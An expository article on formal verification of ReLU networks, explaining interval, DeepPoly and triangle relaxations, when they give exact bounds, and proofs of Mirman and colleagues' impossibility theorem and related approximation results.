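# Which functions ReLU networks can represent when convex relaxations must bound them exactly

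## Networks, relaxations and exact bounds

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates affine steps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative coordinate with zero. Verification means proving that the network's outputs stay within certain limits for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Computing the true limits takes a lot of computation, so verifiers for large networks mostly use a convex relaxation, which puts a convex set around the graph of each ReLU and computes with those sets instead. The resulting bounds contain every true output but are often too wide. Two networks that compute the same function can get different bounds, so for each relaxation one can ask which functions have at least one network whose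 bounds are exact.

The question arose because networks trained to be verifiable were less accurate than ordinary ones, and nobody knew whether the relaxations were the cause. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) puts the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at roughly 60%, compared with ordinary accuracies above 95%.

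### What a verifier has to prove

The ReLU is the function $\rho(v) = \max(v, 0)$. A layer maps $x$ to $\rho(Wx + b)$, with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $b$, and each coordinate of a layer's output is a neuron. A network applies several layers in sequence, and the last one usually omits $\rho$.

It can be hard to tell what function even a tiny network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with three hidden neurons that returns 3.049 at the input (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). The network seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs, but three evaluations don't show how large the error gets elsewhere. A verifier has to determine that for all inputs in a region at once.

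The ReLUs divide the input space into finitely many pieces. The network is affine on each piece and continuous across the boundaries, so it always computes a continuous piecewise-linear function. Conversely, ReLU networks can represent every such function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a result of He and colleagues that $\lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil$ layers are always enough for a function of $d$ variables. Any limits that appear later therefore come from requiring convex relaxations to bound the networks exactly.

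For a network $f$, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, state the verification problem like this: given a polyhedron $X$ of inputs, a vector $c$ and a number $\beta$, is

$$\gamma = \max_{x \in X} \; c \cdot f(x) \;\le\; \beta \;?$$

For an image classifier, $c \cdot f(x)$ would be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, and $\beta$ would be zero or just below it. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that finding a violating input is NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide.

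A relaxed verifier instead computes some $\gamma_R \ge \gamma$. If $\gamma_R \le \beta$, this proves that the property holds. If $\gamma \le \beta < \gamma_R$, the property also holds, but the verifier cannot prove it. These are its only errors, since it never certifies a false property.

### The relaxations

A ReLU whose input $v$ lies in $[l, u]$ outputs $v$ if $l \ge 0$ and zero if $u \le 0$, so in both cases it is linear on the interval. Unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$, cause difficulty because their graph bends at the origin and no straight line fits it.

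Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores two numbers per neuron and nothing else. If the inputs of an affine step lie between the vectors $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$\frac{W(l+u) - |W|(u-l)}{2} + b \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{W(l+u) + |W|(u-l)}{2} + b,$$

where $|W|$ takes absolute values entry by entry. In words, the midpoint of the box goes through the map like any other point, and the half-widths add up with all weights counted as positive. A ReLU sends $[l, u]$ to $[\rho(l), \rho(u)]$. For a single neuron over a box both rules are exact, which makes it a little puzzling at first that IBP is so loose. Mirman and colleagues split the analysis into elementary operations, and there one can see where the loss happens: it happens when a network uses a value twice. The map $x \mapsto (x, x)$ sends $[-1, 1]$ to a diagonal line, but IBP has only boxes to work with and returns the whole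 square. If a later step subtracts one copy from the other, the bounds come out as $[-2, 2]$ when the answer is 0.

DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as another method called CROWN, stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron. Affine steps then cost nothing, and neither do stable ReLUs. For an unstable one it uses

$$\lambda v \;\le\; \rho(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l).$$

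The upper line is the chord from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound. To bound an output from above, the verifier writes it as a linear combination of the last hidden neurons, then replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The resulting linear function is easy to maximise over the input box, because each coordinate can be handled separately.

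Methods differ in how they choose $\lambda$. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes older methods (Fast-Lin, DeepZ) that make the lower line parallel to the chord. DeepPoly normally picks 0 or 1 for each neuron, depending on $l$ and $u$. Current verifiers optimise $\lambda$ over $[0, 1]$, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. For their theorems, Baader and colleagues study two extreme versions, which they call DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1. These set $\lambda$ to 0 at every neuron or to 1 at every neuron, respectively.

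The triangle relaxation uses both extreme lower lines at once:

$$\rho(v) \ge 0, \qquad \rho(v) \ge v, \qquad \rho(v) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l).$$

These three inequalities describe the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over $[l, u]$, the smallest convex set that contains it. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) credits the triangle to Ehlers in 2017. Wong and Kolter built a training method on it in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Because each neuron has two lower lines, the verifier can't use DeepPoly's simple substitution, so it solves one linear program containing the inequalities for all neurons. It also needs $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, and finding the tightest bounds requires solving similar programs for all the earlier layers first.

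IBP, DeepPoly and the triangle are all single-neuron relaxations, in the sense that they bound each ReLU from its own input $v$ alone. Since the triangle is a convex hull, no convex relaxation of this type can beat it. Doing better takes constraints that link several neurons. Practical multi-neuron methods do this for small groups. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, define the ideal case, which they call $\mathcal{P}_1$. Suppose the constraints so far confine the input vector $v$ of a ReLU layer to a convex polytope $S$. Then $\mathcal{P}_1$ takes the convex hull of the whole layer,

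$$\operatorname{conv}\{(v, \rho(v)) : v \in S\},$$

and moves on to the next layer. No relaxation that works one layer at a time can be tighter. (It is also far too expensive to run on large networks, so its role here is mostly that of a yardstick.)

Treating neurons together helps only when their inputs are linked, so it matters a lot that $S$ is a polytope and not just a box. Salman and colleagues proved that over a box, the hull of an entire ReLU layer is the product of its neurons' triangles, because each coordinate varies independently of the others.

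Some papers use these terms differently. For ReLU networks, what Salman and colleagues call the optimal layer-wise relaxation is the triangle, not $\mathcal{P}_1$. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their method a single-neuron relaxation, but it is not one by the definition above, because it takes the hull over all the values that feed into a neuron rather than just over their weighted sum $v$. Their relaxation is strictly tighter than the triangle, and at some points the difference grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

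### Which is tighter

Using a smaller set at each neuron never enlarges the set of possibilities for the whole network. So $\mathcal{P}_1$ is at least as tight as the triangle, and the triangle is at least as tight as DeepPoly with any choice of slopes. DeepPoly-0 is at least as tight as IBP because its lower bound of 0 on an unstable neuron is the same as IBP's, its chord never exceeds $u$, and its linear bounds preserve dependencies between neurons, which IBP discards.

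DeepPoly-1 does not fit into this ordering because neither it nor IBP is always at least as precise as the other. On a single ReLU with input in $[-1, 1]$, DeepPoly-1's only lower bound is $\rho(v) \ge v$, so it returns $[-1, 1]$, while IBP returns the exact range $[0, 1]$. But DeepPoly-1 is more precise on $\rho(x+2) - \rho(x+2)$ with $x$ in the same interval. Both neurons are stable, so DeepPoly-1 treats them as linear, cancels them and returns 0, while IBP subtracts $[1, 3]$ from $[1, 3]$ and gets $[-2, 2]$. Baader and colleagues accordingly list DeepPoly-0 and the triangle, but not DeepPoly-1, as strictly more precise than IBP.

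### Bounds belong to the network

Mao and colleagues use a toy network that is worth working through slowly, because much of what follows is a more elaborate version of it. The network is

$$f(x) = \rho(x) - \rho(x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The network has two hidden neurons, both with input $x$. Their outputs are $c$ and $d$, and the network computes $f = c - d$, which is the zero function.

IBP finds $c \in [0, 1]$ and $d \in [0, 1]$, and therefore $f \in [-1, 1]$.

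DeepPoly has the chord $(x+1)/2$ above each neuron and the line $\lambda x$ below. The upper bound on $f$ takes the chord for $c$ and the lower line for $d$:

$$f \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \lambda x \;=\; \frac12 + \Big(\frac12 - \lambda\Big)x.$$

The right-hand side reaches 1 at $x = 1$ when $\lambda = 0$, and at $x = -1$ when $\lambda = 1$. By symmetry, the lower bound is $-1$ in both cases, so DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 both return $[-1, 1]$, no better than IBP. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the $x$ terms cancel and the bounds become $[-1/2, 1/2]$.

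The triangle allows both $c$ and $d$ to lie anywhere between $\max(0, x)$ and $(x+1)/2$. The linear program uses the same $x$ for both neurons, but for a given $x$ they can still vary independently. The slack is largest at $x = 0$, where each can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the triangle returns $[-1/2, 1/2]$ for $c - d$. Since no convex single-neuron relaxation is tighter, none can return $[0, 0]$ for this network.

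A relaxation that treats the neurons jointly takes the convex hull of the points the layer can produce. All of these points satisfy $c = d$, and so does any average of them, because the equation is linear. The output bounds are therefore $[0, 0]$, which is exact.

| Relaxation | Constraint on one ReLU, $v \in [-1,1]$ | Area | Bounds on $\rho(x)$ | Bounds on $\rho(x)-\rho(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
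| IBP | $0 \le \rho(v) \le 1$ | 2 | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| DeepPoly-0 | $0 \le \rho(v) \le (v+1)/2$ | 1 | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| DeepPoly-1 | $v \le \rho(v) \le (v+1)/2$ | 1 | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| Triangle | $\max(0,v) \le \rho(v) \le (v+1)/2$ | 1/2 | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1/2, 1/2]$ |
| Layer hull ($\mathcal{P}_1$) | same as the triangle | 1/2 | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 0]$ |

The joint treatment works only because it restricts the two neurons' inputs to the diagonal of the square $[-1, 1]^2$, where they are equal. If a verifier computed the neurons' hull over the whole square, then by the result about boxes it would get two ordinary triangles and the interval $[-1/2, 1/2]$ again.

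Triangle bounds depend on the particular network, not just on the function it computes. A network whose weights are all zero computes the zero function, and every relaxation in the table returns $[0, 0]$ for it. If we multiply the output weights of the toy network by 1,000, it still computes zero, but the triangle relaxation now returns $[-500, 500]$.

### Three questions about exactness

A network $h$ encodes a function $f$ on a domain if $h(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain. A relaxation gives exact bounds for $h$ on a region if the lowest and highest outputs it returns are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ there. Such bounds are usually called "precise" in the papers. Only the minimum and maximum have to match, so the triangle relaxation of a single ReLU gives exact bounds of $[0, 1]$ over $[-1, 1]$ even though the triangle contains many points that are not on the ReLU's graph.

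With these definitions one can ask three different things, and the theorems in this field do not all answer the same one.

The most practical question is whether a relaxation bounds a given network exactly, since the verifier often has to work with a network that is already trained. The toy network shows that the triangle relaxation sometimes fails to do this. On realistic networks it fails by a wide margin. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle's linear programs to optimality for networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbation sizes they could certify were only slightly larger than those from a method that needs less computation, and the smallest perturbations that an attack found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified sizes.

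One can also start from a function and ask whether some network that encodes it gets exact bounds on every box inside the domain. The network can have any size and structure, but the same network must work for all boxes. Baader and colleagues define expressivity this way. Requiring a single network is natural for a classifier, since nobody knows in advance which images the boxes will be drawn around.

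The weakest demand is that some network for the function gets exact bounds on one region fixed in advance. Here the designer may build the network for that region, and this turns out to be a large concession. Take $|x|$ on $[-1, 1]$, which $\rho(x) + \rho(-x)$ encodes. IBP returns $[0, 2]$ for this network, although the true range is $[0, 1]$. Now wrap it in one more ReLU:

$$g(x) = 1 - \rho\big(1 - \rho(x) - \rho(-x)\big).$$

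On $[-1, 1]$ this network still computes $|x|$, because the extra ReLU only cuts off values above 1, which $|x|$ never reaches there. IBP goes from $[0, 2]$ to $[-1, 1]$ inside the outer ReLU, then to $[0, 1]$ after it, and returns $[0, 1]$. This bound is exact, even though IBP is the crudest relaxation. On the smaller box $[-1/2, 1/2]$, IBP still returns $[0, 1]$ although the true range is $[0, 1/2]$, so clipping at 1 doesn't help there. Choosing the right clipping level also requires knowing the maximum beforehand, which is what a verifier is supposed to find.

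Exactness on every box requires one network whose bounds are exact for all boxes, whereas exactness on one region allows the network to depend on the region. A network that is exact on every box is therefore exact on any single box, but the example shows that a particular network can be exact on one box without being exact on all of them.

This matters most when two results seem to conflict, or when one seems to improve on the other. Baader and colleagues proved that no network for the maximum of two numbers gets exact triangle bounds on every box. Mao and colleagues proved that every piecewise-linear function has a network with exact $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds on a polytope chosen beforehand, and they present this as a sharp contrast with the earlier impossibility. Some of the contrast is real, but the stronger relaxation doesn't account for all of it, because the two theorems also address different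 questions. Mao and colleagues also proved that $\mathcal{P}_1$ fails by an arbitrarily large margin on some networks. This is consistent with their other theorem because a function can have one network that $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds exactly and another that it bounds very loosely, just as the zero function does for the triangle.

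## Functions that interval propagation can and cannot bound exactly

Although IBP discards how neurons depend on each other, it can bound some functions exactly on every box. A piecewise-linear function of one variable has a network with exact interval bounds on every box if and only if it is monotone, meaning that it never rises in one place and falls in another. Baader and colleagues proved that monotone functions have such networks. An older theorem of Mirman and colleagues implies that non-monotone ones do not, and its proof is short enough to go through in full.

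### Steps, and sums of steps

Take the function that is 0 up to $x = 0$, climbs to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Two networks that encode it are

$$s(x) = 1 - \rho\big(1 - \rho(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad t(x) = \rho(x) - \rho(x-1).$$

On the box $[-1, 2]$ the true range is $[0, 1]$. For $t$, IBP computes

$$\rho(x) \in [0, 2], \quad x - 1 \in [-2, 1], \quad \rho(x-1) \in [0, 1], \quad t(x) \in [0 - 1,\; 2 - 0] = [-1, 2].$$

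The upper bound of 2 combines $\rho(x) = 2$, which needs $x = 2$, with $\rho(x-1) = 0$, which needs $x \le 1$. No input does both. For $s$ the computation goes

$$\rho(x) \in [0, 2], \quad 1 - \rho(x) \in [-1, 1], \quad \rho\big(1 - \rho(x)\big) \in [0, 1], \quad s(x) \in [0, 1],$$

and the result is exact.

The network $s$ is a chain of monotone operations, each with one input and one output. The inner ReLU clips values below 0, and the outer one clips values above 1. Each operation maps the endpoints of an interval to the endpoints of the next, so IBP bounds every step exactly and returns $[s(l), s(u)]$ on any box $[l, u]$.

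The same construction gives a step that starts at $a$, ends at $b$ and has height $\beta \ge 0$:

$$\varphi_{a,b,\beta}(x) = \beta - \rho\Big(\beta - \frac{\beta}{b-a}\,\rho(x-a)\Big).$$

From these steps Baader and colleagues build every monotone function. Suppose $f$ is increasing on $[x_0, x_n]$ and changes slope only at $x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}$. Use one step for each linear piece, as high as the piece rises:

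$$h(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \varphi_{x_i,\,x_{i+1},\,f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i)}(x).$$

At a point in the $j$-th piece, the earlier steps have reached their full heights, which add up to the value of $f$ where the piece begins. The current step adds the increase in $f$ since then, and the later steps are still 0, so $h = f$. On a box $[l, u]$, interval propagation bounds each step by its values at $l$ and $u$. Adding these bounds gives $[f(l), f(u)]$, which is the true range for an increasing function.

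This network uses the input $x$ once for every step. Repeated use of a value makes IBP loose elsewhere, but it does no harm here because every step is smallest at $l$ and largest at $u$. The minima that IBP adds up therefore all occur at the same input, and so do the maxima. In $t$, by contrast, $\rho(x)$ is largest at the right end of the box and $-\rho(x-1)$ is largest at the left end.

For example, let $f$ be the piecewise linear function through $(0,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(3,3)$. On the box $[1/2, 2]$ its range is $[1, 5/2]$. The first step has height 2 and returns $[1, 2]$, and the second has height 1 and returns $[0, 1/2]$. These intervals add up to $[1, 5/2]$, the exact range. The more obvious network $2\rho(x) - \tfrac32\rho(x-1)$ computes the same function, but IBP subtracts $[0, 3/2]$ from $[1, 4]$ and gets $[-1/2, 4]$, which is three times as wide as the range. The step version needs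 a second hidden layer and roughly twice as many ReLUs. For a decreasing function, one builds the network for $-f$ and flips the sign of its output.

### Why the absolute value has no such network

IBP returns $[0, 2]$ for $\rho(x) + \rho(-x)$ on $[-1, 1]$. Clipping the output at 1 makes the bound exact on that box but not on $[-1/2, 1/2]$. The network $s$ gives exact bounds for $t$ on every box, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network, however deep, does the same for $\rho(x) + \rho(-x)$.

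Let $h^\#(B)$ denote the box that IBP returns for a network $h$ and input box $B$, and let $\square(N)$ denote the smallest box containing a set $N$. The symbol $\sqsubset$ means roughly "strictly inside" and is defined exactly below.

**Theorem.** Let $h$ be a ReLU network that maps every point in a non-empty compact set $N$ to the same output $y$. Then there is a box $M \sqsubset \square(N)$ with $y \in h^\#(M)$.

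Let $h$ be any network that encodes $|x|$. It outputs 1 at both $-1$ and $1$, so take $N = \{-1, 1\}$, whose smallest box is $[-1, 1]$. The theorem gives an interval $M = [c, d]$ with $-1 < c \le d < 1$ on which the interval bounds of $h$ contain 1. But $|x|$ stays below 1 on $[c, d]$, so the upper bound there is too high. The same argument works with any $r > 0$ in place of 1, so every network for $|x|$ has an inexact upper bound on some box inside $(-r, r)$.

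Which box fails depends on the network, so the theorem does not name one.

### What "strictly inside" has to mean

The claim is nontrivial only because $M$ must be a strict subset of $\square(N)$. If equality were allowed, $M = \square(N)$ would suffice, because interval bounds always contain the true outputs and so $\square(N)$ contains $N$.

The natural formalization, which requires $M$ to lie in the interior of $\square(N)$ (the set of points with some room around them in every direction), fails when a neuron is constant. For example, take a layer that maps $x$ to $(x, 0)$, with the second neuron unused. For $x \in [-1, 1]$, its outputs form a flat segment in the plane, which has no interior, so a proof that passes boxes from one layer to the next would have no box to pass.

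Mirman and colleagues use the relative interior instead, which ignores directions in which a set has zero width. For boxes, $A \sqsubset B$ ($A$ is a relative subset of $B$) means that the interval of $A$ lies strictly between the endpoints of $B$ in each coordinate where $B$ has positive width, and that $A$ equals $B$ in each coordinate where $B$ is a single number. For example, $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12] \times \{0\} \sqsubset [-1, 1] \times \{0\}$ and $\{3\} \sqsubset \{3\}$. The midpoint of a box is always a relative subset of it.

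If $A$ and $A'$ are both relative subsets of a box $C$, so is the smallest box containing both. If $A \sqsubset B$ and $A' \sqsubset B'$, then $A \times A' \sqsubset B \times B'$. However, a relative subset of one box may not be a relative subset of a larger box. For example, $\{0\} \sqsubset \{0\}$ and $\{0\} \subseteq [0, 1]$, but $\{0\}$ is not a relative subset of $[0, 1]$ because 0 is an endpoint of that interval.

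### The inversion lemma

The proof builds a network from seven operations: composition, duplication $x \mapsto (x, x)$, running two networks in parallel on separate inputs, addition of two numbers, the ReLU, multiplication by a non-zero constant, and constant outputs. These are enough to build fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, so the result doesn't depend on the architecture.

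The main step is a lemma that pulls boxes backwards through a network $h$. Let $X$ be a non-empty compact set of inputs and let $Y$ be a box with $Y \sqsubset \square(h(X))$. Then some box $X' \sqsubset \square(X)$ satisfies $Y \subseteq h^\#(X')$. In other words, if $Y$ lies strictly inside the smallest box around the true outputs, IBP can start from some box strictly inside the smallest box around the inputs and still produce a box that contains $Y$.

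The proof is by induction: assume the lemma for all networks with fewer operations, then go through the ways of building the next one.

- **Composition**, $h = g \circ k$. The lemma for $g$, applied to the set $k(X)$, gives a box $Z \sqsubset \square(k(X))$ with $Y \subseteq g^\#(Z)$. The lemma for $k$ gives $X' \sqsubset \square(X)$ with $Z \subseteq k^\#(X')$. Larger input boxes never get smaller interval bounds, so $Y \subseteq g^\#(k^\#(X'))$. This is why $X$ may be any compact set: $k(X)$ is usually not a box.
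- **Duplication.** Here $Y = Y_1 \times Y_2$, and both factors are relative subsets of $\square(X)$. Let $X'$ be the smallest box containing $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. IBP turns $X'$ into $X' \times X'$, which contains $Y$.
- **Parallel networks.** Apply the lemma to each network separately and take the product of the two boxes.
- **ReLU.** Let $\square(X) = [l, u]$. If $u \le 0$, the only output is 0, so $Y = \{0\}$ and the midpoint of $[l, u]$ will do for $X'$. If $l < 0 < u$, or more generally $l < u$ with $u > 0$, then $Y$ lies strictly between $\rho(l)$ and $u$. All its points are positive, the ReLU leaves them alone, and $X' = Y$ works. If $l = u > 0$, everything is one point.
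- **Addition.** Suppose first that the sums of the points in $X$ are not all equal. Move in a straight line from the lowest corner of $\square(X)$ to the highest. The sum of the coordinates grows steadily and passes the lower end of $Y$, then its upper end, both strictly between the two corners. The points where this happens are opposite corners of a box $X'$, and IBP maps that box exactly onto $Y$. If all the sums equal one number $\sigma$, then $X$ lies on the line $x_1 + x_2 = \sigma$. The centre of $\square(X)$ lies on this line too, so take $X'$ to be the centre.

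For multiplication by a constant, the proof divides $Y$ by the constant, and for a constant output it uses any midpoint. Addition needs two cases because of the awkward property of $\sqsubset$. The interval that IBP computes from the box around $X$ can be larger than the interval around the true sums. If the true sums differ, $Y$ lies strictly inside their interval and so strictly inside the larger one. If they all equal $\sigma$, this no longer follows, and the proof uses the centre of the box instead.

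### Proof of the theorem

The theorem uses the same kind of induction, and the basic operations are now quick. Each of them has a single point that serves as $M$:

| Last operation | Inputs that give the output $y$ | Choice of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | at most one | that input |
| Multiplication by $\kappa \ne 0$ | only $y/\kappa$ | that input |
| Constant | all | midpoint of $\square(N)$ |
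| ReLU, $y > 0$ | only $y$ | that input |
| ReLU, $y = 0$ | all $x \le 0$ | midpoint of $\square(N)$ |
| Addition | the line $x_1 + x_2 = y$ | centre of $\square(N)$ |

For parallel networks, one projects $N$ onto the two groups of inputs, applies the theorem to each network and multiplies the resulting boxes.

The remaining case is composition, $h = g \circ k$. Since $g$ maps every point of $k(N)$ to $y$, the theorem for $g$ gives a box $M' \sqsubset \square(k(N))$ with $y \in g^\#(M')$. The inversion lemma for $k$ then gives $M \sqsubset \square(N)$ with $M' \subseteq k^\#(M)$. Hence $y \in g^\#(k^\#(M)) = h^\#(M)$, which completes the proof.

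The function $\rho(x) + \rho(-x)$, with $y = 1$ and $N = \{-1, 1\}$, illustrates the argument. Its last operation is the addition, which receives the pairs $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ on $N$. The smallest box containing them is the unit square, and the coordinates of its centre $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ sum to 1. We then use the lemma to pull this point back through the earlier operations. The two ReLUs leave it unchanged because both coordinates are positive, and undoing the sign change in the second branch gives $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The first operation duplicates $x$, so a single interval must contain both coordinates. This gives $M = [-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$, on which IBP returns $[0, 1]$ although the true maximum is $\tfrac12$.

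Everything stayed a single point until the duplication, which is the only operation in the proof that can turn a point into a wider box. The step $s$ never duplicates its input, so the proof leads to no contradiction for it. The step outputs 0 at $-3$ and at $-1$, and the box $M$ is the single point $-2$, where the step is also 0.

Mirman and colleagues state that their theorems extend to every monotone bounded activation function. Boundedness doesn't seem to matter for this theorem, since the ReLU itself is unbounded. Suppose the activation $\sigma$ is continuous and non-decreasing. In the lemma, if $\sigma(l) < \sigma(u)$, the ends of $Y$ lie strictly between these values, so by continuity $\sigma$ reaches both ends at points strictly between $l$ and $u$. If $\sigma(l) = \sigma(u)$, the midpoint works. In the theorem, the inputs with $\sigma(x) = y$ form an interval, so the midpoint of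 $\square(N)$ is one of them. This argument covers the sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU functions.

The last step fails when the activation is the absolute value, because $-1$ and $1$ both give 1 but their midpoint gives 0. One such neuron encodes $|x|$ with exact bounds, since IBP uses an activation's true range. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that replacing ReLUs with non-monotone activations did not make networks easier to train or to prove robust.

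### Which functions the theorem rules out

*The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022) is the retitled journal version of the 2021 paper. Its one main result is the non-invertibility theorem, which the abstract summarises as the claim that no network for a non-invertible function can have precise interval bounds everywhere. The 2021 abstract also listed a second result, about networks with one hidden layer, which the new abstract omits.

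Read literally, the claim is too strong. Neither the step $s$, which maps all negative inputs to 0, nor the sum $x + y$ is invertible, yet IBP bounds both exactly on every box. The problem arises more specifically when two inputs share an output that the function does not take anywhere strictly inside the box they span.

For a continuous function $f$ of one variable, this happens exactly when $f$ is not monotone. Suppose $f$ rises from $p$ to $q$ and then falls from $q$ to $r$. Choose a value $y$ below $f(q)$ but above both $f(p)$ and $f(r)$. Let $a$ be the last point before $q$ where $f$ equals $y$, and $b$ the first such point after $q$. Then $f > y$ everywhere between $a$ and $b$. By the theorem, every network for $f$ has a box strictly inside $[a, b]$ whose interval bounds contain $y$, so its lower bound there is too low. A function that falls and then rises gets an upper bound that is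 too high, as $|x|$ did. Together with the sums of steps, this settles the case of one variable completely. (The absolute value is convex, and DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation do have exact networks for convex functions of one variable, so the obstacle here is specific to intervals.)

With two variables, monotonicity no longer guarantees that some ReLU network for the function has exact interval bounds. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ increases in both inputs and equals 0 at $(0, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. These points span the box $[-1, 0]^2$, and the maximum is negative strictly inside it because both coordinates are. But for every ReLU network that computes the maximum, there is a smaller box strictly inside $[-1, 0]^2$ on which the interval bounds contain 0, so they are not exact.

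### Three points that no network can be proved to classify

Mirman and colleagues turn the theorem into a statement about classifying the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$, which have the labels $-1$, $1$ and $-1$. A network classifies an input by the sign of its output. It is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if the sign is right for all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each point, and provably robust (with IBP) if the interval bounds for these three boxes also have the right signs. The points are 2 apart, so the boxes don't touch at radii below 1, and ideally a network would work for all such radii.

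Robustness alone is easy to achieve. The network $1 - \rho(x) - \rho(-x)$, which computes $1 - |x|$, has one hidden layer and is robust at every radius below 1. For any finite set of labelled points on the line, Mirman and colleagues construct a one-hidden-layer network that is also robust. They place a tent function over each point, positive or negative according to its label, extending on either side by the smallest distance between two points.

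No ReLU network is provably robust at all these radii. Suppose some network $h$ were. It would be positive on $(-1, 1)$ and negative just outside, so by continuity $h(-1) = h(1) = 0$. The theorem with $y = 0$ gives an interval $[a, b]$ with $-1 < a \le b < 1$ and $0 \in h^\#([a, b])$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$, which is below 1. Since $[a, b]$ lies inside $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, the interval bounds at radius $\varepsilon$ around the middle point contain 0, which contradicts provable robustness because it requires these bounds to be positive.

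The proof leaves open how close to 1 a network can get, and the steps from earlier answer this. Choose a width $w$ between 0 and 1 and let

$$A(x) = \varphi_{-1-w,\,-1+w,\,2}(x), \qquad h_w(x) = A(x) + A(-x) - 3.$$

The step $A$ rises from 0 to 2 around $x = -1$, where it equals 1, and its mirror image $A(-x)$ falls from 2 to 0 around $x = 1$. So $h_w$ is 1 in the middle, $-1$ far out on both sides, and 0 at $x = \pm 1$. IBP bounds each step exactly, so its lower bound on $h_w$ within radius $\varepsilon$ of the middle point is $2A(-\varepsilon) - 3$, which is positive as long as $\varepsilon < 1 - w/2$. The bounds around the outer points have the right sign at every radius below 1.

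The table gives the radius below which IBP can prove each point robust. All three networks are in fact robust at every radius below 1.

| Network | Hidden layers | Point $-2$ | Point $0$ | Point $2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tents, term by term | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/11 |
| $1 - \rho(x) - \rho(-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $h_w$ | 2 | 1 | $1 - w/2$ | 1 |

With $w = 0.02$, the third network is provably robust at every radius below 0.99. Its slope near $-1$ and $1$ is 50 for this $w$, and grows without limit as the radius approaches 1. The corollary rules out only a single network that covers all radii below 1.

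This weakens Mirman and colleagues' claim that their impossibility results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, because tests of certified accuracy usually fix one radius in advance, and for these three points a suitable network exists at any fixed radius below 1. More generally, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function there are networks whose interval bounds are arbitrarily close to the true ones. The doctoral thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024) notes that one hidden layer is not enough for this.

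## How closely interval propagation can approximate any function

In full, the approximation theorem that Baader and colleagues proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* reads as follows.

**Theorem.** Let $f$ be a continuous real-valued function on a compact set $\Gamma \subset \mathbb{R}^m$, and let $\delta > 0$. Then there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $B$ in $\Gamma$,

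$$[l + \delta,\; u - \delta] \;\subseteq\; n^\#(B) \;\subseteq\; [l - \delta,\; u + \delta],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$.

If $B$ is a single point, the interval theorem reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, $|n(x) - f(x)| \le \delta$. The interval bounds always contain the outputs of $n$, but $n$ only approximates $f$, so they can miss up to $\delta$ at either end of the range of $f$. The interval theorem also holds for every relaxation at least as tight as IBP, including DeepPoly-0 and the triangle. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies networks that compute with floating-point numbers instead of real numbers.

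### The absolute value, cut into slices

Clipping a network for $|x|$ at height 1 makes the interval bounds exact on $[-1, 1]$ but not on smaller boxes. The remedy is to clip at many heights. Cut the range $[0, 1]$ into $N$ slices of height $h = 1/N$, and let $S_k$ be the step that rises from 0 at $x = kh$ to 1 at $x = (k+1)h$. Write $c(y) = 1 - \rho(1 - y)$ for the operation that replaces values above 1 with 1. The network is

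$$n(x) = h \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c\big(S_k(x) + S_k(-x)\big).$$

For any $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, one of the two steps in each slice is 0, and the other steps add up to $|x|$, so $n$ encodes the absolute value exactly.

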